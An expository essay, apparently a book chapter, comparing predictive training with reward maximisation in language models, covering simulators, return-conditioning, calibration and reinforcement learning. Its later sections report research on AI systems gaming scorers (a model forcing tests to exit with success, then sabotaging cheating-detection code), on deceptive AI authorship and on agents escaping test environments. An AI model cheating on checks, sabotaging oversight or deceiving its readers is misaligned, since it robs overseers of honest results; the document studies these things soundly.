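Much of the text used to train language models shows people trying to get something. Suppose a model trained on thousands of email exchanges about used boats is given one that ends with a buyer offering 400 for a boat priced at 600. To predict the reply well, the model has to give high probability to the kind of message sellers write when they want a better price, which might mention the new engine or hint at another buyer. If someone connects the model to a real email account and sends a reply sampled from it, a real buyer may pay more.

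Log loss did not reward the model for the price. The sampled reply bargains because the sellers in the data do, and a perfect predictor with no goals of its own would reproduce this. Bargaining differs from writing L to make the next token easier to predict, because it helps the seller get money and does not reduce the model's loss.

### Simulators and simulacra

In Janus's terms, the trained network is the simulator, a rule for continuing any context, and the boat seller is a simulacrum.

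Janus compared a predictive network and the characters it simulates to the laws of physics and the things that obey them. One student failing an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics prevent passing, since another student who obeys the same laws may pass. Similarly, a network may give a wrong answer only because the context set up a character who would get it wrong. The same network might give the right answer in another context.

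A base model is distinct from the agents it predicts. One text can contain a buyer and a seller with opposite aims, and the network predicts both. A character can disappear when the scene changes, and in a story about an ambitious villain, the most likely continuation may be the villain's downfall. Janus thought theorists had been unknowingly assuming that the trained policy and the observed agent are the same thing, which is roughly true of a program trained by reinforcement learning to play one game.

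Janus derived the prediction orthogonality thesis from this. The name refers to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. In Janus's version, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. A strong predictor of chess games can write the moves of a beginner or a champion, but a weak one can write only the beginner's.

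The thesis assumes inner alignment, as Janus's argument about incentives does, because a network with its own goal might distort its characters to serve that goal. It also assumes that agents are predictable and that the network can infer from its training data how a given kind of agent behaves. If nobody in the corpus resembles the agent that a context describes, many predictions fit the training data equally well. The claim about "any objective" is therefore about what predictors can do in principle.

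Hubinger and colleagues consider the thesis basically right and find it hopeful, because it suggests that people can direct a predictor towards aims they choose. But those aims need not be good. The same network can simulate a careful doctor or a skilled swindler, depending on the context.

### Whether it matters where the goal is

If a simulated swindler's email empties someone's bank account, the harm to the victim is the same whether the network or only the character wanted the money. Veedrac makes a longer argument from this point in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay that Janus cited.

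The essay describes a hypothetical language model that is very capable but has no wants, no memory between runs and no plans longer than about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

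Veedrac explains this answer without assuming that the model has a hidden motive. The model has learned what capable, helpful people would suggest, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good suggestion. If the owner runs it, some of the copies may detect that they are uncoordinated and write code to coordinate themselves. In Veedrac's scenario, this grows into a mass of programs that improve themselves in pursuit of paperclips, although no single run of the model is any smarter than before. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from very good answers to broad questions, which bring dangerous tools within reach, and that agents are the most accessible of those tools.

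The story is a thought experiment, and its later steps depend on every earlier one working. In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, one reader called the idea that a system's power to optimise has nothing to do with whether it is an agent clearly false under any reasonable definitions. The objection has some merit, since the program in the story is itself an agent from the moment it runs. The story supports a narrower claim, that a system without goals can produce one with goals if the context makes that a good answer. Another reader gave the example of an extremely precise measurement, which might take dangerous abilities to obtain but would produce only a harmless number. The breadth of the question therefore matters as well as the quality of the answer.

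It still matters in practice whether a goal belongs to the network or only to a character it writes. At the end of the essay, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it, and nothing happens. Veedrac grants that an agent working to get its code run would be much harder to refuse. The owner's chance to refuse also disappears if software runs the model's code without anyone reading it. A character's aims end with its context, whereas a goal in the network could affect every text the network writes. So Veedrac is right that a model without goals can do harm, but knowing where the goal is helps to predict what the model will do next.

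### Asking a predictor for a result

A user who wants the full price for the boat can begin the context with a line saying that the seller in the following exchange got the full price. The user then doesn't have to rely on the model happening to simulate a talented seller. Prediction starts to work like optimisation because the model predicts what sellers who got the full price wrote.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method for choosing actions. The training data were records of agents playing games and controlling simulated robots, with each step labelled with its return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. A transformer learned to predict each action from the return-to-go, the state and the earlier steps. When actions came from a fixed list, it was trained with log loss on the recorded agent's actions. To use the network, a person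 sets a high target return, lets the network choose an action, reduces the target by any reward the action earns, and repeats.

In one test of the Decision Transformer, an agent has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room, and reach a door in the third. It earns a reward only at the door, and only if it has the key. The training data were 10,000 records of random play, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. When asked for a successful run, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. The success rate was 1.6% for a network that learned from the same records without the return labels, and 13.3% for Conservative Q-Learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates future rewards.

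The training loss depended only on how well the network predicted random play, so nothing rewarded picking up the key. But every successful record includes picking up the key, so when the context contains the label for success, the network gives a high probability to that action. The resulting behaviour looks like planning for a distant reward, but it comes from training on fixed data with the simulation objective.

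Chen and colleagues also trained a network only on the successful records, and it succeeded 95.1% of the time. In this task, conditioning amounted to imitating the agents that had succeeded. Conditioning can do more when data are scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, the Decision Transformer trained on 1% of a large dataset and scored 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. A network that imitated all the records scored 138.9, and one that imitated only the best tenth scored 28.5. The Decision Transformer could also learn how the game works from the poor records.

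Janus used this work to argue that a predictor can surpass everyone it learned from, and described the method as matching the best of its kind after training on random behaviour. That description combines two separate results. The results from random data come from small tasks, such as the key-and-door task or finding the shortest path through a graph, while the competitive scores on standard benchmarks came from training on records of agents that had already learned a good deal. The rise from 3.1% to 94.6% is enough to support Janus's argument, though every successful route in that task could already have been in the records.

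The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the central limitation of such methods as difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means joining parts of different records. Suppose one traveller goes from A to B and then gets lost, while another starts at C, passes through B and gets home. A planner at A would combine the first traveller's route to B with the second's route home from there. But the records contain no successful trip from A, so a network asked to produce one has to extrapolate.

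### When the good result was luck

Suppose an agent can choose a safe act that always gives a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. A network that had learned a large set of records perfectly would respond to requests as follows.

| Requested return | Act chosen | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gamble | −3.5 |
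| 1 | Safe act | 1 |
| −5 | Gamble | −3.5 |

Every record with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a request for 10 always selects it. More data wouldn't help, because the forecast is already correct that an agent that received 10 gambled. The error is using that forecast as advice, since the records with a return of 10 leave out every agent that gambled and lost.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) analysed this problem with a similar game, in which a safe act and two gambles appear equally often in the data. The safe act always returns 1, but one of the gambles also returns 1 some of the time. When asked for a return of 1, the network therefore chooses that gamble in a third of cases, and its average return is −0.17.

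They also proved when a request is reliable. For a network that has learned the exact probabilities in the records, it can meet a request every time if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I=z),$$

where $s_t$ is the next state, the $a$'s are the agent's actions, and $I=z$ means that the record achieved the requested result. In words, knowing that the request succeeded must give no extra information about what the environment did. In the gamble it gives a great deal, since the gamble always wins in the selected records and wins one time in ten in the world. If the environment involves no chance, the condition always holds. Most of the usual test environments involve little or none, which according to Paster and colleagues is why the weakness had gone largely unnoticed. They count conversation among the real tasks that do involve chance.

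This is close to the self-delusion in the prize and frog example, except that the network treats the requested result, rather than its own choice, as evidence about the world.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next. It then labels each record with the average return of its group. In the worked example, the gambles would all carry the label −3.5 and the safe acts the label 1, so asking for the highest available return selects the safe act. On the researchers' gambling game, where the best possible average is 1, ESPER reached 1.0 and ordinary return-conditioning −0.02. ESPER also raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. With ESPER's labels, the network predicts what agents did when their way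 of acting pays well on average, rather than what they did when things turned out well. A reward maximiser tries to raise that same average.

The same problem arises whenever a prompt asks a language model for success. A request for the diary of an investor who turned a thousand dollars into a million will tend to produce an account of reckless bets, because most people who did that took reckless bets and were lucky.

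### How far conditioning moves a distribution

The strength of a request has an exact measure. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over whole texts, and let $E$ be the event that a text has the requested property. Conditioning removes every text without the property and divides the probability of each remaining text by $P(E)$. The log ratio of new to old probability is therefore the same for every remaining text, and the KL divergence is

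$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid E)\,\|\,P\big)=\sum_{x\in E}P(x\mid E)\,\log\frac{P(x\mid E)}{P(x)}=\ln\frac{1}{P(E)}.$$

For an event with a probability of 1%, this is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. It is 3.5 nats for success in the task with the key and the door, and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. Sampling texts from $P$ until one has the property gives the same distribution as conditioning, and takes 100 attempts on average for a 1% event. No other distribution that guarantees the property is closer to $P$. If texts with the property earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, the KL-regularised optimum approaches this conditioned distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero.

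This limits the optimisation, because no text or kind of text can become more than $1/P(E)$ times as probable as before. Suppose 1% of the boat sellers get the full price, and one seller in a million threatens the buyer with violence. After conditioning on the full price, the probability of a threat is at most one in ten thousand. A policy that maximised the price with no penalty would put all its probability on whichever message worked best, however rare it was in the data.

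An increase by a factor of up to 100 can still make harmful behaviour common. Suppose sellers invent a rival buyer in 2% of all exchanges, but in half of those that end at the full price. Requesting the full price then raises the probability of this lie from 2% to 50%. The divergence measures only how improbable the requested result was, not what people did to achieve it.

A user can also add requests one after another. If each new condition has a probability of 1% given the ones before, ten of them together move the distribution by 46 nats. Some text may then be up to $10^{20}$ times as probable as before, and a limit that high rules out almost nothing.

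In the gamble, conditioning on a return of 10 mostly changes the predicted outcome, which the agent can't control. If half the records contain the gamble, that return has a probability of 0.05, and conditioning on it shifts the distribution by ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Of this, ln 2 (0.7 nats) is the shift from an even choice to always gambling. The other ln 10 (2.3 nats) is the shift from winning one time in ten to always winning, but the real odds don't change, so the agent always takes the more dangerous action and still wins only one time in ten.

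### When the likely author is another AI

All these requests concern text or other recorded data, so Hubinger and colleagues call them observation conditionals. One can condition on a page that claims to solve a problem, but not directly on the problem having been solved. When the researchers gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote text claiming to present a full solution. They point out that nobody could tell whether this text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

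A good predictor also has to infer who probably wrote a text, and Hubinger and colleagues see this as the major challenge in using predictive models safely. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The same will happen with other kinds of work as AI systems improve, so a user who asks for something better than people usually produce may get a prediction of what an AI would write.

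Suppose AI systems write 1% of all texts, and a human text meets the requested standard once in 100,000 times and an AI text once in 100. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 91% that an AI wrote a text of that standard. If people meet the standard one time in ten, the probability is at most about 9%, even if AI systems always do. Ambitious requests are therefore the dangerous ones, and the limit from the previous section does not prevent this danger, because it allows a very improbable request to make a very improbable author likely.

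Hubinger and colleagues worry most about asking a model for a complete solution to the alignment problem dated a year from now. People are unlikely to find one so soon, so the model might predict that the most likely source is a deceptive AI that published the document to manipulate its readers, and then produce the manipulative text. The model wouldn't have to be superintelligent for this to be harmful, because even a human researcher trying to write what a hostile superintelligence would write is a bad source of advice. The deceptive AI wouldn't have to exist either, since the model only has to treat it as possible.

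Asking a predictor about the future is therefore safe when dangerous AI systems are unlikely to exist in that future, but not when they are likely. Predictors used in this way would be safe mainly in worlds that were going to be safe anyway.

Hubinger and colleagues propose asking for human work, specifically what people would produce in a world without advanced AI, whether now or later. Developers could label every training text with its true date and web address, so that users could ask for a text from a particular source and time. They could also remove training text that makes the desired situation look implausible.

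They acknowledge that each of these measures has a weakness. A network may predict that the metadata are false, so they advise developers never to train on false metadata. Filtering helps only if the network doesn't begin to predict the filter. Asking about the present instead of the future keeps future AI systems out of the prediction, but it also makes an advanced result more surprising, so the network gives more weight to strange explanations for it.

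In 2023 there was little evidence that models make such inferences. It consisted mainly of one sample, in which a GPT-3.5 model wrote an essay on the future of AI and, at the end, attributed it to "an AI writer". When the author line came before the essay, the model filled in the name Sophia. The model had been trained further after pretraining, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

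The argument about base rates holds in any case, and the base rate of AI-written text is rising as model outputs return as training data. A model may even infer that it wrote the context itself. Any continuation is then a correct prediction of what it would write next, so accuracy no longer determines the output. Chatbot prompts also remove the need to infer authorship when they introduce the next speaker as an AI assistant. The model then predicts an AI directly, which Hubinger and colleagues consider highly unsafe, and its output depends on what it has learned about how AI systems behave.

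### How text about AI affects a model's behaviour

Training text contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A network that learns from these stories to predict how "an AI assistant" will act might then act the same way, an effect that Turner has called self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI.

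The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens and then on 50 billion more of higher quality. The first model used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds (9.3% of the main dataset) and replaced them with other documents from the same source. The last two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents described AI systems that behave badly in high-stakes situations for one model, and systems that behave well for the other.

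The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each offering an AI two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which they had based on textbooks, to see whether any effect carried over. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

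| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to held-out situations. The bad examples added six points where the documents matched the questions and nothing elsewhere. So the evidence that stories about bad AI cause harm comes mainly from the version trained without text about AI, which also lacked other material that the filter caught. Random guessing would give 50%, so a model that makes the bad choice 45% of the time may have only a weak tendency either way, and the figure doesn't show that it learned to scheme.

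Hubinger and colleagues had suggested filtering, among other measures. In this experiment it had less effect than adding good examples, perhaps because the added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. A model that has read nothing about such situations has little basis for predicting what an AI would do in them. However, these results do not test Hubinger and colleagues' larger worry, which concerns requests so ambitious that only a superhuman AI could plausibly have met them.

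Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. It consisted of example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose badly 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. Even the model that had seen bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. If so, the idea that a model acts out whatever it has read about AI is incomplete.

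The timing of the documents made only a small difference. Models that saw the good examples throughout training made bad choices 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the last 1% of training. Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The researchers list several limits. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many steps with real tools, which models of this size can't do. They trained each version once, so the error bars cover changes in prompt wording but not chance differences between training runs. Good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful outputs begins to behave badly in general. The post-training included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable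 answers, which is now common at the leading companies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of the good examples would survive it.

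## What measurements show when predictors are trained on reward

If prediction and reward have different effects on a network, the difference should show in a comparison between a base model and a version trained further on reward. If the arguments so far are right, the reward-trained version should be more confident, less varied, and more ready to exploit its scorer and pursue intermediate goals such as acquiring resources. The evidence is good on confidence, mixed on variety and thin on intermediate goals. Exploitation is easy to find, but few studies have a control that can show whether the objective causes it.

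### Confidence before and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations to test their theory that base models should be calibrated on the meaning of their answers. They used base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of their four question sets contain mathematics, one at primary-school level and one mostly at competition level. The other two contain trivia and obscure facts. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) by chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the answer.

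The researchers used 50 responses per question and measured confidence as their theory defines it, as the share of responses in the largest group. The calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Post-trained models were often overconfident. The table gives the errors of three Qwen3 models on the competition-level problems.

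| Model and answer style | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is only possible if a model gives the same answer almost every time and is wrong on about 19 questions in 20. That is extreme even for competition problems answered without working, and the test may have contributed. Some models, especially Qwen's, reasoned at length when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded those responses. Other model families had smaller errors. Mistral-Large-Instruct's ranged from 0.185 to 0.310 across the three styles.

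Chain of thought worsened calibration in base models too, as the theory predicted. Surprisingly, base models that reasoned were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the same answer and the other 20 give various other answers, the model's confidence in that answer is 60%, but the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. In the table, post-trained models that reasoned had smaller calibration errors than base models that reasoned, so post-training doesn't worsen calibration in every setting.

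Nakkiran and colleagues also checked the proposed mechanism. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. The add-on only had to match the model's answers, whether or not they were correct. In the cases where the add-on failed, mostly those with chain of thought, the model was also badly calibrated.

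Post-trained models differ from their base models in more than reward training. Most have also learned from example conversations, and in these tests they received formatting instructions that the base models did not. A cleaner comparison follows one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters through two further stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss on example conversations, left it fairly well calibrated. Direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a proper score, then made it significantly overconfident. This supports the theory, but the evidence comes from only one model. Because direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, the result shows the effect of replacing a proper score with an improper one, not the effect of scoring a model on its own rollouts.

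The good results for base models also depend on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Why grading encourages guessing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a 30% chance of getting someone's birthday right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models use this kind of grading, so developers who tune their models to do well on them end up with models that guess when they are unsure. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

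Reward isn't the only cause. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models which predict text well should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend that result by comparing generation with a simpler task. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the data and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and use the language model to sort them, calling a statement valid if its probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible falsehoods and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid statements. If the model sorts a fraction $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ wrongly, the share of falsehoods in the text it generates satisfies

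$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration and should be small after pretraining. For birthdays the model cannot know, sorting true from false is no better than chance, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is close to one-half. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the second term is tiny. Nearly every such birthday the model writes will therefore be false. More generally, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

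This holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model that matched the data perfectly would not make such mistakes, but training it would take an impractical amount of text. The proof covers any method of fitting a distribution to text, including next-token prediction.

So a base model and a reward maximiser can both give a false birthday, but their repeated answers should differ. A calibrated base model with no information about the date spreads its probability over the whole year. Each sample is probably false, but someone who draws 50 of them can tell from the disagreement that the model lacks the information. The best policy under right-or-wrong grading is to give the most likely date every time, so repeated samples agree. DeepSeek-V3's three dates suggest that its training had taught it to guess, or at least hadn't taught it to abstain, without making it give the same guess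 every time.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few special tests for falsehoods would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and abstaining scored 0, for example, a model would raise its expected score by guessing only when it was more than 75% sure. They base their account of post-training on incentives and don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from grading. They also cite work in which training on human preferences reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so reward can correct errors that a base model copies from its data.

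### Putting a proper score into the reward

Nothing prevents a reward from containing a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer $y$ together with a stated confidence $q$, and rewarded it with

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability $p$, stating $q=p$ gives the highest expected reward, which is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, an honest model expects 0.49, and one that claims 99% expects 0.41. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

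Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. An honest model's expected reward would then be $p$ minus the entropy of the outcome, which is negative when $p = 0.5$ (0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193). The model could get zero by giving a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would beat an honest attempt whenever $p$ was below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues show that the method works only with suitably bounded proper scores.

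The researchers used GRPO without a KL penalty to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
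|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Their results show this only on the other tasks. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, and the figures suggest that it fell because the model got more answers right. The model trained on right-or-wrong reward seems to have claimed near-certainty on everything, since a model that always claims certainty has an error of 0.37 if it is right 63% of the time and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

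The base model's error of 0.53 is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings because the two studies measure different things. Nakkiran's team counted how often sampled answers agreed, while Damani's asked the model to write its confidence as a number. A base model writes the kind of number that people write in such a context, whether or not it matches how often its own answers are right. Training with the Brier score therefore taught the model a skill that the base model lacked, rather than restoring one that it had lost through reward training.

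The combined reward also leaves answers just as concentrated, since its optimum is still a single answer, now with a calibrated confidence. On mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first imitated 500 written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but became much less accurate on other kinds of question. Where only reliable confidence estimates are needed, a second network can be trained to judge the first. This gave errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, nearly as good as the combined reward, but it requires running two large models.

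### Range when a model gets many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Researchers use it to measure how many different problems a model can solve at all. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and after reward training it always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 50 and the base model solves about 5. With 64 attempts, the trained model still solves 50, but the base model solves about 96.

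*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern across several model families and training algorithms, and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Reward-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse when $k$ was large. The base models could also already generate the reasoning that the trained models produced. The paper concludes that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve, whereas distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning. Distillation commonly uses log loss on text that another model wrote, so in that comparison the predictive method extends the range of reasoning a model can produce.

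A base model gives almost every text some probability, so whether a solution is already in the model is a matter of degree, and one that appears once in a million samples is of little use. When $k$ is large, the model is also more likely to guess correctly by luck on problems where the answer is a single number.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report results on both sides. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write database queries, using the Bird collection. They tested it on Bird, on Spider, which has different databases, and on mathematics. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

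| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL method | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

GRPO raised the model's score by 16 points with one attempt but lowered it by 7 points with 16 attempts. As the number of attempts increased to 256, the GRPO-trained model's score levelled off at about 75%. Training on queries also made the model somewhat worse at mathematics.

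Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a different result. After GRPO on mathematics, it solved an average of 67.7% of problems across seven tests when allowed many attempts, up from 65.4%. It did worse only on the two hardest tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, solving two fewer of the 30 problems in each. The gain shows that reward training needn't narrow the range of problems a model can solve in the number of attempts people might realistically make. It doesn't refute the claim about large $k$, since these tests allowed at most 64 attempts. The Qwen result is also closer to a comparison with a pure predictor, because the Llama model in these experiments had already been through post-training.

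The forward KL method kept most of the range on Spider and all of it on mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues credit the direction of the divergence, but they also dropped the reward on problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts. On those problems, they trained the model to keep giving high probability to correct answers it had produced before training began. Apart from a constant, this objective is log loss on fixed texts, so the method mixes some of the simulation objective back into reinforcement learning. On the remaining problems, they used the reward without a penalty.

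On Bird itself, the two directions of the divergence did equally well with 16 attempts, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that direction matters less than many writers assume. The large differences appear on tasks outside the training data, where rehearsing old answers should help whatever the divergence. A version with a related divergence used only 8% of the problems for rehearsal and still scored 73.5% on Bird with 16 attempts, compared with 67.7% for GRPO.

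The evidence for distribution matching in *Beyond Mode Collapse* is harder to interpret. Besides the improvement on text puzzles reported earlier, the paper's method raised solution quality on a visual version of the puzzles from 38.4% to 43.1%. Matching the target distribution without the GRPO objective gave 38.5%, so the gain came from combining the two. The paper treats better solutions as a sign of wider exploration, but its training curves show lower entropy, meaning less random outputs, for the new method than for GRPO. The model may therefore have learned to solve the puzzles more reliably without keeping a broader range of solutions.

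Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, used a very small problem, which let them measure variety more directly. They trained a single-layer transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 points, first by imitating ten sample paths for each pair of points and then by policy gradient. The model's outputs became less varied as it improved, and variety kept falling after it reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. With exact gradients, variety should stop falling at that point. But training uses a limited number of samples and reinforces each correct path that happens to come up, so chance alone can favour some paths over others.

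In the same experiments, a KL penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat. Q-learning kept both its variety and full accuracy, as long as it also received rewards for intermediate steps. Since Q-learning also maximises reward, the algorithm, not the objective, determines which answers survive when many are equally good. This result comes from a toy model, and Wang and colleagues note that engineers rarely use Q-learning on language models.

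Another possibility is that the usual KL penalty fails to preserve range because engineers implement it badly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that GRPO commonly penalises each token only for its own departure from the reference model. But an early token also determines which contexts come next, and so how far later tokens will depart. Ignoring this is like crediting the first token in the L/R task only for its own reward.

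Subtracting the penalty from the reward works in simpler algorithms but causes problems in GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of $p$, this division makes GRPO maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. The slope of that function is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$, so a small improvement on a question the model almost never or almost always solves counts about five times as much as on one it solves half the time. A penalty mixed into the reward would distort these weights. Yao and colleagues therefore apply the penalty after the division, and include the departures of all later tokens in each token's penalty. They report that on mathematics this kept entropy higher than the usual penalty did and, in their main test with a large model, solved more problems within 16 attempts. If that holds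 up elsewhere, some of the lost range in earlier studies reflects a faulty penalty and is weak evidence about reward maximisation itself.

### Exploiting the scorer

Reward hacking, as when a model in the MONA experiment wrote trivial tests for its own code, has no counterpart in pretraining on a fixed corpus. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat like this. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either synthetic documents or the prompt. One trick makes a test program exit with a success signal before running any tests. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train real products and that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

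The model learned to cheat on programming tests, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

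Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause it. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but largely stopped generalising to other bad behaviour, even though it earned the same reward for the same actions. A plausible explanation is that pretraining text usually portrays people who cheat against instructions as dishonest, but not people who break a test on request. Reinforcing cheating against instructions would then also strengthen whatever the network had learned about dishonest characters.

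The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat. Models can also learn this from their ordinary training text or by trial and error, but this experiment doesn't show how often they would.

A trained model's abilities can be hard to measure if it cheats on tests. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't regard the figures as robust. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents which had broken out of a test environment seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

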